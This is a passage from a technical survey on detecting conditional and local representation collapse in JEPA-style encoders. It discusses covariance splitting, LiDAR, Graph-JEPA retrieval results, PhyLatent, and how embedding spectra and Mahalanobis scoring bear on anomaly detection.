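A rank that returns to normal doesn't prove that the model has recovered. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, raised the learning rate 16-fold for 200 updates in eight small language models. Within ten updates, the stable rank of the token embeddings fell below 1.5, the paper's threshold for collapse. In all eight models it later climbed back to at least half its healthy value without treatment. But the models' loss was still 0.86 to 1.04 nats higher than that of copies trained without the disturbance, a large gap. After a rank alarm, the model therefore needs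 a new performance test even if its rank returns to normal.

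## Finding collapse that a healthy overall rank hides

Conditional collapse may not show in the spectrum of a whole probe set, because differences between situations can account for nearly all the variance and spread across every direction. Detecting it requires measuring variation within situations separately from variation between them.

### Splitting the covariance

Suppose the probe set consists of groups, such as junctions, motorways and car parks. Group k has nₖ embeddings with mean z̄ₖ. The covariance matrix of the whole set is then exactly C = B + W, where

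B = (1/N) Σₖ nₖ (z̄ₖ − z̄)(z̄ₖ − z̄)ᵀ

W = (1/N) Σₖ Σ_{i in k} (zᵢ − z̄ₖ)(zᵢ − z̄ₖ)ᵀ

The between-group part, B, describes how the group averages differ from each other, and the within-group part, W, describes how embeddings differ from their own group's average. A matrix's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is its total variance, so the within-group share of the variance is tr W / tr C.

The table shows three imaginary encoders with 100 coordinates and a probe set of 101 equally common situations. The effective ranks are over eigenvalues.

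| Encoder | Variance between groups | Variance within groups | Effective rank of C | Within-group share | Effective rank of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.5 in every direction | 0.5 in every direction | 100 | 50% | 100 |
| Tight clumps | 1 in every direction | 0.0001 in every direction | 100 | 0.01% | 100 |
| Flat clumps | 1 in every direction | 5 in two directions, 0 in the rest | 90 | 9% | 2 |

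The overall rank barely distinguishes the tight clumps from the flat ones. Detecting both requires the within-group rank and the within-group share of variance. The rank misses the tight clumps because effective rank does not depend on how large the variation is, and the share does not show that the flat clumps vary in only two directions.

The rank of B is at most the number of groups minus one. An ordinary check would catch an encoder that collapses onto three categories, because its overall rank is about 2, but could miss one that collapses onto hundreds, because it can have full rank.

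### How to measure it

1. Choose groups that the model can recognise from the context and within which the detector has to find anomalies. For a car this might be the type of road or the camera's location, and for a robot the starting state. The labels should come from metadata or a separate model, because clustering the encoder's own embeddings produces tight groups by construction.
2. Collect many independent inputs per group. The average of n embeddings retains 1/n of their within-group variance, which makes B look too large. With equal groups, the correction is to subtract W/(n − 1) from B and then multiply W by n/(n − 1). Without it, pure noise in groups of three would appear to have a third of its variance between groups.
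3. Compute the within-group share and the effective ranks of B and W.
4. Repeat this with the same groups on the raw inputs, the simulator's physical state or the embeddings of a general-purpose encoder. Clips of an empty car park may really be almost identical, so a low share is worrying mainly if the inputs have a much higher one.
5. Repeat it on the model's predictions, which can be nearly constant within a group even if the targets are not.

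### LiDAR

The best-known measure built on this split serves a different purpose. Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, wanted to separate useful variation from variation that a model produces only because its training penalises collapse. They make each image its own group, whose members are the altered versions that the training method uses, such as crops or masked copies. Variation within a group then counts as noise. LiDAR is the effective rank, over eigenvalues, of

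W^(−1/2) B W^(−1/2)

after adding a tiny constant to the diagonal of W so that the inverse exists. Each direction counts according to its ratio of variance between images to variance between versions of one image.

Suppose 10 coordinates track the scene, with variance 1 between images and 0.1 between versions, and another 90 contain random noise with variance 1, drawn anew for each version. The covariance effective rank is almost 100, but LiDAR is 10. Thilak and colleagues prove more generally that adding independent noise coordinates cannot noticeably raise LiDAR if the added constant is small enough.

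LiDAR treats whatever changes between versions of an image as noise. If the masks sometimes cover a pedestrian, part of the pedestrian's effect on the embedding counts as noise, which is a problem for a detector that should notice pedestrians. LiDAR also ignores the absolute size of the variance. A direction with variance 1 between images and 0.01 between versions counts the same as one with 0.0001 and 0.000001, although the second would barely affect a straight-line surprise score.

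LiDAR also doesn't reliably reveal conditional collapse. An encoder that gave every image in a category the same embedding could still reach a LiDAR of 100 if there were 101 categories. Grouping by situation instead of by image would make the collapse even harder to detect, because the formula would then treat differences within a situation as noise.

LiDAR was designed to predict how accurately a linear classifier would perform, and it did this well. On I-JEPA, an image JEPA, Thilak and colleagues varied four training settings one at a time and compared each metric's ranking of the models with their ranking by accuracy. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. LiDAR reached 0.82 and RankMe 0.58. But RankMe rose to 0.75 when they computed it on masked images, and this version did best in a second experiment with 20 random combinations of settings, reaching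 0.90 against LiDAR's 0.84. Part of LiDAR's advantage therefore comes from using altered inputs rather than from the split. They also found cases in which LiDAR correlated negatively with accuracy, especially for VICReg's larger embeddings.

The LiDAR paper used 1,000 images with 50 versions each for I-JEPA, and 10,000 images with 10 versions each for VICReg, because LiDAR cannot exceed the number of images. LiDAR is hard to compare between methods because its value depends on how each method alters images. *IConE* (Almpanakis and Kreshuk, 2026) reports it alongside RankMe as a second indicator of collapse in medical image models. Neither measures how much two images of the same category differ.

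### Graph-JEPA: the right type of text, but not the right paper

Rabby and Auer's August 2026 study of a model of scientific papers shows how conditional collapse can pass the usual checks. They turned each of 57,903 papers into a small graph of its claims, method, results, evidence and implications, and embedded each piece of text with a frozen sentence encoder. A Graph-JEPA then learned to predict the embedding of one hidden part (the claims, method or results) from the rest of the paper.

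The usual checks looked good, and the training loss converged. A linear probe classified papers into 488 research fields with an accuracy of 0.871, while always guessing the most common field would have scored below 0.05. The node-level effective rank (over singular values, centred) was between 18 and 47 out of 128.

The real test was retrieval. For each of 4,000 papers, Rabby and Auer ranked the corresponding parts of all 57,903 papers by their similarity to the model's prediction. If r is the rank of the correct part, the score in bits is

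(average log₂ r expected by chance) − (average log₂ r observed)

The trained model scored 0.00 bits, on a scale where random ranking scores 0 and always ranking the correct part first scores 14.379. A permutation test gave p = 0.98, so the model's score was indistinguishable from chance.

Several simpler methods found the right paper almost every time. The maximum differs slightly between rows because some tests used 58,145 papers.

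| Method | Bits recovered | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Graph-JEPA | 0.00 | 14.379 |
| Average of the other parts' frozen embeddings, no training | 14.281 | 14.385 |
| The same, with the sentence encoder that fed the Graph-JEPA | 13.865 | 14.379 |
| Keyword search | 14.335 | 14.385 |
| Keyword search without shared five-word phrases | 14.250 | 14.385 |
| Predictor of the same architecture, trained on frozen embeddings | 14.220 | 14.385 |

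The information was therefore in the inputs, and copied phrases don't explain why the task was so easy. The last row shows that the masking and scoring code worked with a trained predictor. The control used different input features and a different training setup from the full model, so it doesn't show which part of the full model failed.

Rabby and Auer also ruled out two possible causes of the retrieval failure within the model. Retrieval failed equally for methods, where each paper has exactly one node, so the failure did not come from averaging several nodes and blurring a paper's identity. A version without layers that pass information between nodes also scored at chance, so the failure did not depend on those layers making nodes too similar. Adding such layers did lower the node-level rank from 54.9 to 18.0.

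### Where the information about papers went

Paper identity accounted for 86.05% of the variance in the frozen input embeddings and 0.39% in the trained embeddings, while the share for text type rose from 0.40% to 99.61%. The size of the fall in paper identity's share is approximate, because the 86.05% comes from a different sentence encoder than the one that fed the Graph-JEPA. The fall itself isn't in doubt, since simple averaging recovered 13.865 bits from the model's own inputs.

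This comparison of inputs with outputs doesn't show that training destroyed the information. When Rabby and Auer measured the three types together, the effective rank was already about 2 before training and stayed there. The untrained network may have suppressed the differences between papers, and training may never have restored them.

That rank of 2 would have been a warning. The node-level rank of 18 looked healthy because it matches the average of the ranks for methods (47.4), claims (5.4) and results (2.0). The rank for methods was high because the little variation that remained among them spread over many directions, as in the tight clumps above.

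The predictions were even more uniform than the targets, with an effective rank of 1.9 compared with 18.1 for the candidate targets. The mean prediction vector was 162 times as long as the typical distance between it and a prediction, so 4,000 different papers produced nearly the same vector. Whitening or otherwise transforming the embeddings before the search gained at most 0.4 bits. Identical predictions stay identical after any transformation, so every search would return the candidates in the same order.

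In a simulated search among 20,000 items, where the maximum was 12.8 bits, a within-group share of 10% reduced retrieval by only 0.6 bits, a share of 1% by 9.0 bits, and the real model's measured share of 0.39% by 11.0 bits. Whitening the real model's inputs before training raised the share in its trained embeddings from 0.39% to 9.86%, but retrieval stayed at 0 bits.

The probe's success is consistent with this explanation. All the parts of a paper share its research field, so the probe could not have identified the field from embeddings that contained only the type of text. Some information about papers must have survived in the small remaining differences, which a trained classifier can magnify.

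Changing the loss made the largest difference. In a revised version, Rabby and Auer subtracted each type's average from the targets and used a contrastive loss, which rewards a prediction for being closer to its own target than to the other targets in the batch. This version recovered 14.359 bits. With everything else the same, a regression loss, which only rewards closeness to the correct target, recovered 0.307 bits, even though its training loss fell almost to zero (1.9 × 10⁻²⁵).

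The comparison is strong evidence that the loss matters, although it rests on one run of each version. Something else that changed between the two setups must also have contributed to the original failure, because a contrastive loss recovered nothing in the original setup, while the revised setup reached 14.289 bits even without subtracting the averages. The implementation also didn't reproduce Graph-JEPA's published accuracy on MUTAG, a standard benchmark (0.686 instead of 0.874), and the results come from a single collection of papers, so they show what can happen but not how often.

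### Why the loss permits it

Rabby and Auer prove that an encoding of the category alone can be a global minimum of the prediction loss. Let c be the context, including a cue for which type of part is missing, and t the missing part. Let f be the context encoder and predictor together, and g the target encoder. The loss is

R = E‖f(c) − g(t)‖²

The proof takes four steps:

1. Assign a fixed vector γ(a) to each type a, for example one vector to all methods and another to all results.
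2. Let g output γ(type of t), whatever else t contains.
3. Let f output the same vector, which is possible because the cue reveals the type.
4. The prediction now always equals the target, so R = 0. A squared distance can't be negative, so no solution has a lower loss.

An averaged target encoder doesn't prevent this, because its weights match the context encoder's once training has settled, and both can then produce γ.

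If the context also determines the exact missing part, so that t = Ψ(c) for some function Ψ, then any g that gives each part its own embedding also has zero loss when f(c) = g(Ψ(c)). A loss of zero therefore doesn't show whether the embeddings distinguish papers or only types. The proof also doesn't show that training will reach the category-only solution, especially since Ponce and colleagues proved that training with a stop-gradient doesn't generally minimise this loss.

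When there are few categories, a variance-covariance penalty can rule out a solution that gives every member of a category the same embedding. With three categories, the embeddings would vary in at most two directions, so they couldn't fill a 128-dimensional space. But 129 equally common categories can sit at the corners of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, which gives the embeddings equal variance in all 128 directions and no correlation between coordinates. If the context reveals the category, both the prediction loss and the penalty can then be zero even though the embeddings don't distinguish between members of the same category.

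### What this implies for a surprise score

Rabby and Auer tested retrieval, so the consequences for anomaly detection are an inference. Suppose a video encoder represents only the kind of situation, and the first frames are enough to identify it. The prediction and the target then match on every ordinary clip. They also match on every abnormal clip that the encoder places in the expected category, so the earlier example of a car on the wrong side of the road would have an anomaly score of zero.

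Such a model could still detect a flooded road if the encoder placed it in a different category from a dry one. A test set of dramatic anomalies could therefore make the detector look good even if it missed odd instances of familiar situations. If the collapse were less extreme, an odd instance would change the score a little, and detecting it would depend on how much the score varies between normal clips.

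### Local collapse in LeWorldModel

When a simulator supplies the exact physical state, one can check local differences without choosing categories. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *PhyLatent*, did this in August 2026 for LeWorldModel, whose SIGReg term keeps the overall cloud of embeddings spread out. They tested whether distances between embeddings, rescaled to unit length, follow physical distances, and defined three kinds of failure:

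- **Physical invariance collapse.** Take a frame, a physically similar frame and a physically different one, and keep only the cases where the similar frame has the closer embedding. Then change the brightness, tint or texture of all three in the same way. The test fails if the similar frame is no longer closer.
- **Physical distinguishability collapse.** Take one comparison frame from the physically nearest quarter and one from the farthest quarter. The test fails if the far frame's embedding is no farther away than the near frame's.
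- **Counterfactual dynamics collapse.** Run seven action sequences from the same starting state and compare pairs of outcomes. Keep the cases where the encoder, given the real outcomes, places a physically very different pair farther apart than a similar pair. The test fails if the model's predicted outcomes don't preserve that order.

Zeng and colleagues then trained a modified model, PhyLatent. The table gives failure rates and planning success for LeWorldModel, then PhyLatent. The counterfactual rates are for outcomes 25 simulation steps ahead, which is the planner's horizon.

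| Task | Invariance failures | Distinguishability failures | Counterfactual failures | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 19.6% → 11.0% | 45.5% → 32.8% | 14.5% → 7.7% | 69.7% → 81.7% |
| TwoRoom | 17.2% → 4.7% | 47.7% → 26.7% | 14.1% → 9.2% | 83.2% → 96.8% |
| Reacher | 18.6% → 7.7% | 47.6% → 33.5% | 15.5% → 15.1% | 82.3% → 82.2% |
| PushT | 9.9% → 3.4% | 38.4% → 30.7% | 6.6% → 2.1% | 84.5% → 85.5% |

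Distances unrelated to the physical state would fail the distinguishability test about 50% of the time, and LeWorldModel did only slightly better than that on three of the four tasks. In one failed attempt on Cube, its chosen plan left the cube 10 cm from the goal, while another candidate plan would have left it 1.5 cm away. Even when given images of the real outcomes, the encoder placed the worse one closer to the goal.

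"Collapse" may be too strong a word for this. A linear readout of LeWorldModel's Cube embeddings explained 74% of the variance in the physical state, so much of the information was still there, but the distances between embeddings didn't reflect it well. Some of the mismatch may also come from the definition of physical distance, which gives equal weight to every standardised coordinate, including the gripper's opening and the cube's position. Poor distances are still a problem for a surprise score, because the score is a distance.

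PhyLatent keeps SIGReg and adds five terms to the loss. They penalise changes in the embedding when only the image's colours and brightness change, make the physical state recoverable from the embeddings and predictions, align predicted futures with observed ones, push apart the predicted futures of different actions, and train a small network to recognise noise added to future embeddings. The physical-state term needs physical measurements during training, which a simulator provides but ordinary driving video doesn't.

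That term accounted for much of the benefit on Cube and TwoRoom, where adding it alone raised success to 80.7% and 96.3%. On Reacher, it lowered success from 82.3% to 67.2%. Failure rates didn't track success closely. Removing the alignment term on Cube reduced distinguishability failures from 32.8% to 28.9%, but success also fell, from 81.7% to 79.3%. Each result comes from one trained model per task, so small differences may not hold after retraining. The counterfactual change on Reacher is within the statistical uncertainty even for that one model.

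Zeng and colleagues didn't test a surprise score, but the invariance failures they found suggest that a change in lighting could cause false alarms. Training against such failures may not generalise, since PhyLatent succeeded less often than LeWorldModel on TwoRoom (44.7% versus 77.3%) when they added an unfamiliar texture to the images. Such training could also make real colour anomalies harder to detect, and LeWorldModel's score already responded only weakly to those.

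## What the spectrum of normal data says about anomalies

Measurements on normal data cannot show whether an encoder responds to something that never varies in that data. A small example proves this for the embedding spectrum and every other statistic of normal embeddings.

### Three encoders

Suppose three numbers, s₁, s₂ and a, describe the state of the world. On normal data, s₁ and s₂ are independent and each have variance 1, while a is always 0. An anomaly sets a to 5. For example, a could be the amount of smoke on the road when the probe set has no smoke in it.

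The table compares three encoders. As in the earlier two-number example, the model predicts s₁ and s₂ with noise of standard deviation 0.1. It predicts that a is 0 because a was 0 in all the data it was given. The anomaly begins after the context ends, so it doesn't change the predictions. The effective rank is calculated from eigenvalues.

| Encoder | Output | Effective rank on normal data | Expected squared error, normal | Expected squared error, anomaly |
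|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (s₁, s₂) | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | (s₁, s₂ + a) | 2 | 0.02 | 25.02 |
| 3 | (s₁, a) | 1 | 0.01 | 25.01 |

Encoders 1 and 2 give identical embeddings for every normal input, so anything computed from those embeddings is also identical, including the whole spectrum, the intrinsic dimension, the within-group share of variance and the accuracy of any probe. The same predictor works equally well for both encoders, with the same loss. Yet only encoder 2 registers the anomaly, so no statistic of normal embeddings is enough to show that a score will detect it.

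Encoder 3 has an effective rank of 1 on normal data but registers the anomaly fully. High rank is therefore not necessary either.

The argument's one assumption is that the anomaly changes something that did not vary in the probe set. That something can be a combination of features that each did vary. For example, where people drive on the right, cars on the right of the picture usually move away from the camera and cars on the left move towards it. Let q be the side and r the direction, each coded as +1 or −1 so that q = r in all normal traffic. Both features vary in the probe set, but q − r is always zero, so an encoder that outputs q and one that outputs r are identical on normal data. If a car ahead drifts onto the wrong side, q changes and r doesn't, so q − r is no longer zero and only the first encoder's output changes.

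If a varies in the probe set and someone has recorded its value, they can test whether the embeddings depend on it. The spectrum alone would still give little evidence of this dependence. If a had variance 0.01 and were independent of s₂, the second eigenvalue would be 1.01 for encoder 2 and 1 for encoder 1, but one could not tell from the value 1.01 that a was the cause.

Distinguishing encoders 1 and 2 requires information about how they behave away from normal data. One source is the Jacobian, which lists how fast each embedding coordinate changes with each input. *Beyond Generative Priors* (2026) describes JEPA-SCORE, which adds up the logarithms of the Jacobian's singular values at a given input and tends to be higher where training data are dense. If the inputs are s₁, s₂ and a, JEPA-SCORE is 0 for encoder 1, 0.35 for encoder 2 and 0 for encoder 3. It therefore doesn't distinguish encoder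 1 from encoder 3, although the full Jacobian distinguishes all three. Even the full Jacobian describes only very small changes around one input. A guarantee that the encoder preserves distances everywhere would also provide enough information, but a spectrum doesn't give that guarantee.

The proof rules out any guarantee that the shape of an encoder's normal embeddings predicts how it responds to anomalies. The two could still be correlated in practice, because real encoders come from a few kinds of architecture and training. Researchers have mostly looked for this correlation in the directions where normal embeddings vary least.

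### Whitening and Mahalanobis scoring

A small shift can be strong evidence of an anomaly if it occurs in a direction where normal embeddings hardly vary. Plain distance ignores this, but whitening takes it into account. Let μ be the mean of the normal embeddings, and let uᵢ and λᵢ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. Whitening an embedding z gives the coordinates

wᵢ = uᵢ·(z − μ)/√λᵢ

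Each coordinate has variance 1 on normal data. The squared length of w is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

M² = Σ (uᵢ·(z − μ))²/λᵢ

This measures how unusual an embedding is without using a prediction. The equivalent surprise score replaces z − μ with the prediction error and uses the mean and covariance of the errors on normal data.

The benefit depends on how much noise remains. The earlier encoder multiplied y by 0.01, so the anomaly moved the embedding by 0.05. If the noise shrank along with the feature, its standard deviation in the embedding is 0.001, and the anomaly's shift is 50 standard deviations. But if a noise floor of 0.05 remains, perhaps from low-precision arithmetic, the same shift is about 1 standard deviation. A threshold on that coordinate that lets through 95% of normal inputs would then catch about 17% of such anomalies.

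A Mahalanobis score also sums over many coordinates, which can hide a moderate shift in one of them. If the D whitened coordinates are independent and normally distributed, the squared score M² has a mean of D and a standard deviation of √(2D). With 200 coordinates, the mean is 200 and the standard deviation is 20. A shift of 3 standard deviations in one coordinate adds only 9 to the mean of M², which is hard to notice when M² already varies by about 20. A shift of 50 standard deviations adds 2,500.

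Estimating the smallest eigenvalues is another difficulty. When the probe set has no more inputs than the embedding has coordinates, some estimated eigenvalues are exactly zero and the formula divides by zero. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which replaces the estimated covariance matrix C with

(1 − ρ)C + ρ(tr C/D)I

where I is the identity matrix and ρ lies between 0 and 1. This adds the same amount to every eigenvalue after scaling them down slightly. As Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, point out, it also limits how far the score can magnify a weak direction. Adding 0.0025 to each eigenvalue in the example above would reduce the anomaly's contribution from 2,500 to 1, even without a noise floor.

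### Anomalies in low-variance directions

Two studies from 2020 found that low-variance directions can be very informative. Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, looked for defects in MVTec, a set of photographs of products and materials in 15 categories. They used EfficientNet-B4, a network trained to classify ImageNet photos, and fitted a mean and covariance to its embeddings of normal photos. At the layer that worked best, plain distance from the mean had an AUROC of 0.829. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation raised this to 0.851, and the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.967.

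They then repeated the Mahalanobis test with only some of the principal components, the directions given by the eigenvectors.

| Components kept | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 272 | 0.967 |
| Largest, holding 99% of the variance | 0.934 |
| Largest, holding 95% | 0.871 |
| Smallest, holding 1% | 0.961 |
| Smallest, holding 0.1% | 0.945 |
| Smallest, holding 0.01% (about 16 components) | 0.896 |

The lowest-variance components, which together hold 1% of the variance, detected anomalies better than all the other components combined. The common practice of compressing embeddings by keeping 99% of the variance could therefore remove much of the information a detector needs.

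Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found a similar pattern in a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of ten kinds of object. The anomalies were photos of house numbers. After subtracting the nearest class mean from each embedding, the nine largest components detected the anomalies with an AUROC of 0.881, and the other 503 with 0.941. They also split the components without subtracting class means. A new classifier trained on the nine largest recognised the object in 94.1% of photos, as many as with all 512. A classifier trained on the other 503 reached only 20.5%, yet those components still detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.939. Knowing which directions matter for a standard probe can therefore be almost useless for finding those that matter for anomalies.

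Some of this advantage may come from the number of components, since 503 have more chances to respond than nine. The number explains less of the MVTec result, where about 16 components with a ten-thousandth of the variance still reached 0.896.

Low-variance directions also cause false alarms. On MVTec, Rippel and colleagues set a threshold that should have flagged 0.3% of normal images if the embeddings followed a bell curve. With the smaller EfficientNet-B0, it flagged 13.5% of them using all components, 5.8% using only the largest and 18.9% using only the smallest. The categories average only about 240 normal training images, so small eigenvalues are hard to estimate even with the altered copies Rippel and colleagues added.

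In *Gaussian Image Anomaly Detection with Greedy Eigencomponent Selection*, Gula and Bertoldo (2023) dispute that either high or low variance is a good guide to which components to keep. They also used MVTec and EfficientNet-B0, but added components one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the AUROC. The chosen components came from all over the spectrum, in no obvious order. In some categories, fewer than ten were enough to separate every defective product from every normal one.

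The perfect scores are less impressive than they sound, because Gula and Bertoldo deliberately chose the components on the same images they used for the final score. When they chose components using one type of defect and tested on the others, the scores were lower and varied a lot. The random-looking order is also weak evidence against the 2020 results. Many components were redundant, so chance differences in the test set could determine which of several equally good ones came first. But the study does undermine any rule that keeps only the smallest or only the largest components. An engineer who doesn't know the anomalies in advance has little basis for discarding any component.

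In all of these studies, the network learned its features from the varied photos of ImageNet or CIFAR-10, not from the normal products alone. Rippel and colleagues argue that a model trained only on normal images would struggle to learn features that hardly vary across those images. Their network resembled encoder 3, which has a direction for *a* even though *a* is constant in the probe set.

### The dispute over compact embeddings

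If directions in which normal data varies little are useful for detecting anomalies, making normal embeddings more compact might help, because it would create more such directions. But it might also stop the encoder from responding in those directions at all, even to anomalies. Let σ be the spread of normal data in some direction and Δ the shift that an anomaly causes there. Detection depends on Δ/σ, and two recent theories make opposite assumptions about Δ.

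*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the gap Δ between the normal and shifted averages stays above a fixed minimum as the spread σ of normal data shrinks. If the threshold is halfway between the two averages, the false-alarm rate is at most 4σ²/Δ² by Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity strays far from its average. This bound goes to zero as normal data become more compact.

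Yang, Kar and colleagues instead assume that abnormal embeddings also stay close to the subspace that normal ones occupy. If the part of an embedding outside that subspace has an average squared length of at most τ² in both groups, ignoring that part changes the average squared distance between two embeddings by at most 4τ². When τ² is small, a plain distance score gains almost nothing from directions outside the subspace. The normal spectrum can support this assumption for normal inputs but not for abnormal ones.

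Most of the evidence comes from out-of-distribution detection, the task of flagging inputs unlike a model's training data. The models are usually supervised classifiers, whose embeddings often undergo neural collapse late in training. In neural collapse, each class's embeddings shrink towards their average, and the class averages spread out to the corners of a simplex. Neural collapse is a supervised version of conditional collapse, with the labels as the categories.

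Papers in this field often report FPR95, the error rate on one group (normal inputs or anomalies) when the threshold classifies 95% of the other group correctly. The choice of group varies between papers, so an FPR95 of 30% can mean that the detector missed 30% of anomalies or that it flagged 30% of normal inputs.

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) provides evidence that compactness helps anomaly detection. The researchers trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on eight other datasets. They added a loss term that kept the backbone's embeddings spread out, and a projector with fixed weights that encouraged collapse. The score, computed from the classifier's outputs, is high when the classifier strongly favours one class. The table shows the share of anomalies missed when the threshold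 accepts 95% of normal images, and the error of a new classifier trained on the unfamiliar datasets.

| Network | Part | Within-class spread (NC1) | Anomalies missed | Error on new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Projector | 0.39 | 65.1% | 66.4% |
| VGG17 | Backbone | 2.18 | 87.6% | 41.9% |
| ResNet18 | Projector | 0.34 | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| ResNet18 | Backbone | 1.76 | 86.2% | 47.7% |
| ViT-T | Projector | 2.75 | 83.2% | 63.5% |
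| ViT-T | Backbone | 5.77 | 90.9% | 52.6% |

In all three networks, the more collapsed part detected more anomalies but transferred worse to new classes. Across the layers of one VGG17, the degree of collapse correlated with detection at 0.77, though layers differ in more than compactness. In other results from the same paper, tighter classes didn't always go with better detection. A VGG17 with a shallower projector had slightly tighter classes than the one in the table (0.375 versus 0.393) but missed 87.4% of anomalies instead of 65.1%. The full method also improved detection in ViT-T while making its classes slightly less tight. Even the best of these detectors missed most anomalies.

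Yang, Kar and colleagues found evidence that compactness hurts anomaly detection. They trained classifiers on eight datasets that each contain one kind of picture, such as tissue samples or satellite images. In six of them, the effective rank (over eigenvalues) of the 2,048-dimensional embeddings ended between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of training classes. To counteract this, they trained the network to predict what DINOv2, a general self-supervised encoder, represents about each image beyond its class. The table gives the share of normal images that a Mahalanobis score flags when it catches 95% of anomalies, averaged over the eight datasets.

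| Encoder | Anomalies from another domain | Unseen classes from the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned with the extra task | 13.9% | 59.1% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 22.3% | 68.3% |
| DINOv2, unchanged | 1.1% | 81.2% |

The extra task raised the effective rank in 39 of 40 ResNet-50 comparisons, for example from 4.5 to 47.0 on yoga poses. It also taught the network specific information from DINOv2, so the higher rank may be a by-product of the improvement rather than its cause.

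The results support a weaker claim than the theory makes. On the six most compact datasets, abnormal inputs had more energy outside the main subspace than normal ones in 28 of 30 comparisons, so the encoders still responded there, though perhaps weakly. This may be why the Mahalanobis score did much better on the fine-tuned ResNet-50 than a score based on the classifier's outputs (25.6% against 52.7%, where lower is better).

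In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) tested compactness more directly by adding CenterLoss, which pulls each embedding towards its class centre, to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Classification accuracy rose, but the average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images fell from 0.948 to 0.937. This is a small drop in one small study, and the detector had trained on examples of one of the three kinds of anomaly in the test.

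Peng and colleagues tried to recover weak anomaly signals from low-variance directions without retraining the network. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, the main subspace held 28 times as much variance as the remaining directions, and in the CIFAR-100 version it held 490 times as much. They measured the distance to nearby normal embeddings separately in the two parts, standardised both distances using normal data, and averaged them. For the CIFAR-100 network with handwritten digits as anomalies, this reduced FPR95 from 31.3% to 2.3%. The encoder's output therefore already contained a signal for the digits that was obscured when distance was measured without this rescaling.

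On ImageNet, the same method lowered the average FPR95 only from 57.1% to 54.6%. On ImageNet-O, a set of photos that classifiers tend to mistake for familiar objects, the rate rose from 64.9% to 74.5%. Rescaling magnifies whatever is in the directions where normal data varies little, and for some anomalies that seems to be mostly noise.

In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) removed the component of each embedding that lies along the predicted class's weight vector. They found that the direction of the remainder, not only its size, helps detect anomalies. Comparing each remainder with the average remainder for that class gave an average AUROC of 0.813 over five combinations of network and dataset. A score from the classifier's outputs averaged 0.806, and the two combined averaged 0.849. The method was weaker on anomalies that closely resemble the training classes. It also needs class labels,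 which aren't available for a surprise score on ordinary video.

These results are easier to reconcile if the best detector depends on how compact the embeddings are. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared many detectors on classifiers trained in several ways. Differences in neural collapse between models correlated with differences in detector rankings (0.37 to 0.70). Detectors based on class centres or decision boundaries did better when collapse was strong, while those based on gradients or the shape of the normal data did better when it was weak. Discarding low-variance components broadly improved detection in their convolutional networks, which is another reason not to treat the 2020 results as a general rule.

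They also used eight measures of neural collapse, all computed on training data, to choose detectors for a network architecture that was not used to fit the method. Compared with using the strongest single detector, this reduced the performance gap to the best possible choice by 55% to 80%. Statistics of normal data can therefore help choose a detector, but learning how they relate to detector performance required many models with known results on anomalies. Nobody has done the same for JEPA surprise scores.

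### From classifiers to JEPAs

Training a classifier favours discarding information that doesn't help identify the class. A JEPA has no class labels, and its loss instead favours discarding information that can't be predicted from the context. The information discarded can therefore be very different. For example, a car's colour hardly helps to classify it as a car, but it stays the same from frame to frame, so a video JEPA can represent it without adding much to its prediction loss.

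The expected shape of the embeddings also depends on how the encoder is trained. Complete neural collapse confines the embeddings of a classifier with K classes to at most K − 1 directions, leaving no variance in the others. SIGReg, the regulariser of Balestriero and LeCun, instead pushes a JEPA's embeddings towards equal variance in every direction. If training achieves this, whitening the embeddings changes only their overall scale, and any anomaly lies in directions where normal data also varies, as in encoder 2.

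This is less of a problem for a surprise score than for a score based on distance from the normal average. In encoder 2, the shift of 5 is 5 standard deviations of the normal embeddings but 50 standard deviations of the normal prediction errors, because the predictor accounts for most of the variation in s₂. For a surprise score, the useful quiet directions are those where the errors are small, even if the embeddings vary widely, so the covariance of the errors is more relevant to whitening than the covariance of the embeddings. The error covariance still can't distinguish encoder 1 from encoder 2, because their errors on normal data are identical.

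Classifiers and JEPAs do share one weakness. Suppose a linear encoder multiplies a by a weight v. If a is 0 throughout training, v has no effect on the embeddings, so neither a prediction loss nor a penalty on their distribution provides any gradient for it. Without weight decay, v keeps its random starting value. With weight decay at rate κ, it shrinks as

v(t) = v(0) exp(−κt)

Yang, Kar and colleagues reach a similar result for a regularised linear classifier, whose best solution ignores any direction unrelated to the label.

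The variety of the training data may matter more than the rank on the probe set. An encoder trained on varied video could have a low rank on clips of one quiet car park and still respond strongly to smoke. An encoder trained only on that car park could spread its embeddings evenly over every direction and respond to smoke only by chance.

Fine-tuning could turn the first kind of encoder into the second. Yang, Kar and colleagues found that fine-tuning DINOv2 on a single domain made it much worse at detecting anomalies from other domains, though somewhat better at detecting unseen classes from the same domain. Their fine-tuning was supervised, and none of these studies tested whether further JEPA training on one road network has the same effect. Many features in a deep network share the same weights, so updates that improve predictions of normal traffic could weaken or strengthen the response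 to smoke.

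## What the mathematical guarantees against collapse cover

Several papers prove that their training method prevents collapse. Most of these theorems concern only how widely the embeddings spread, so they rule out constant embeddings but don't establish what information the embeddings carry or which anomalies a surprise score detects. A few theorems guarantee that the embeddings preserve particular differences between inputs. These can imply that the score detects certain anomalies, but they rely on strong assumptions that ordinary driving video probably violates.

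### Bounds on the covariance

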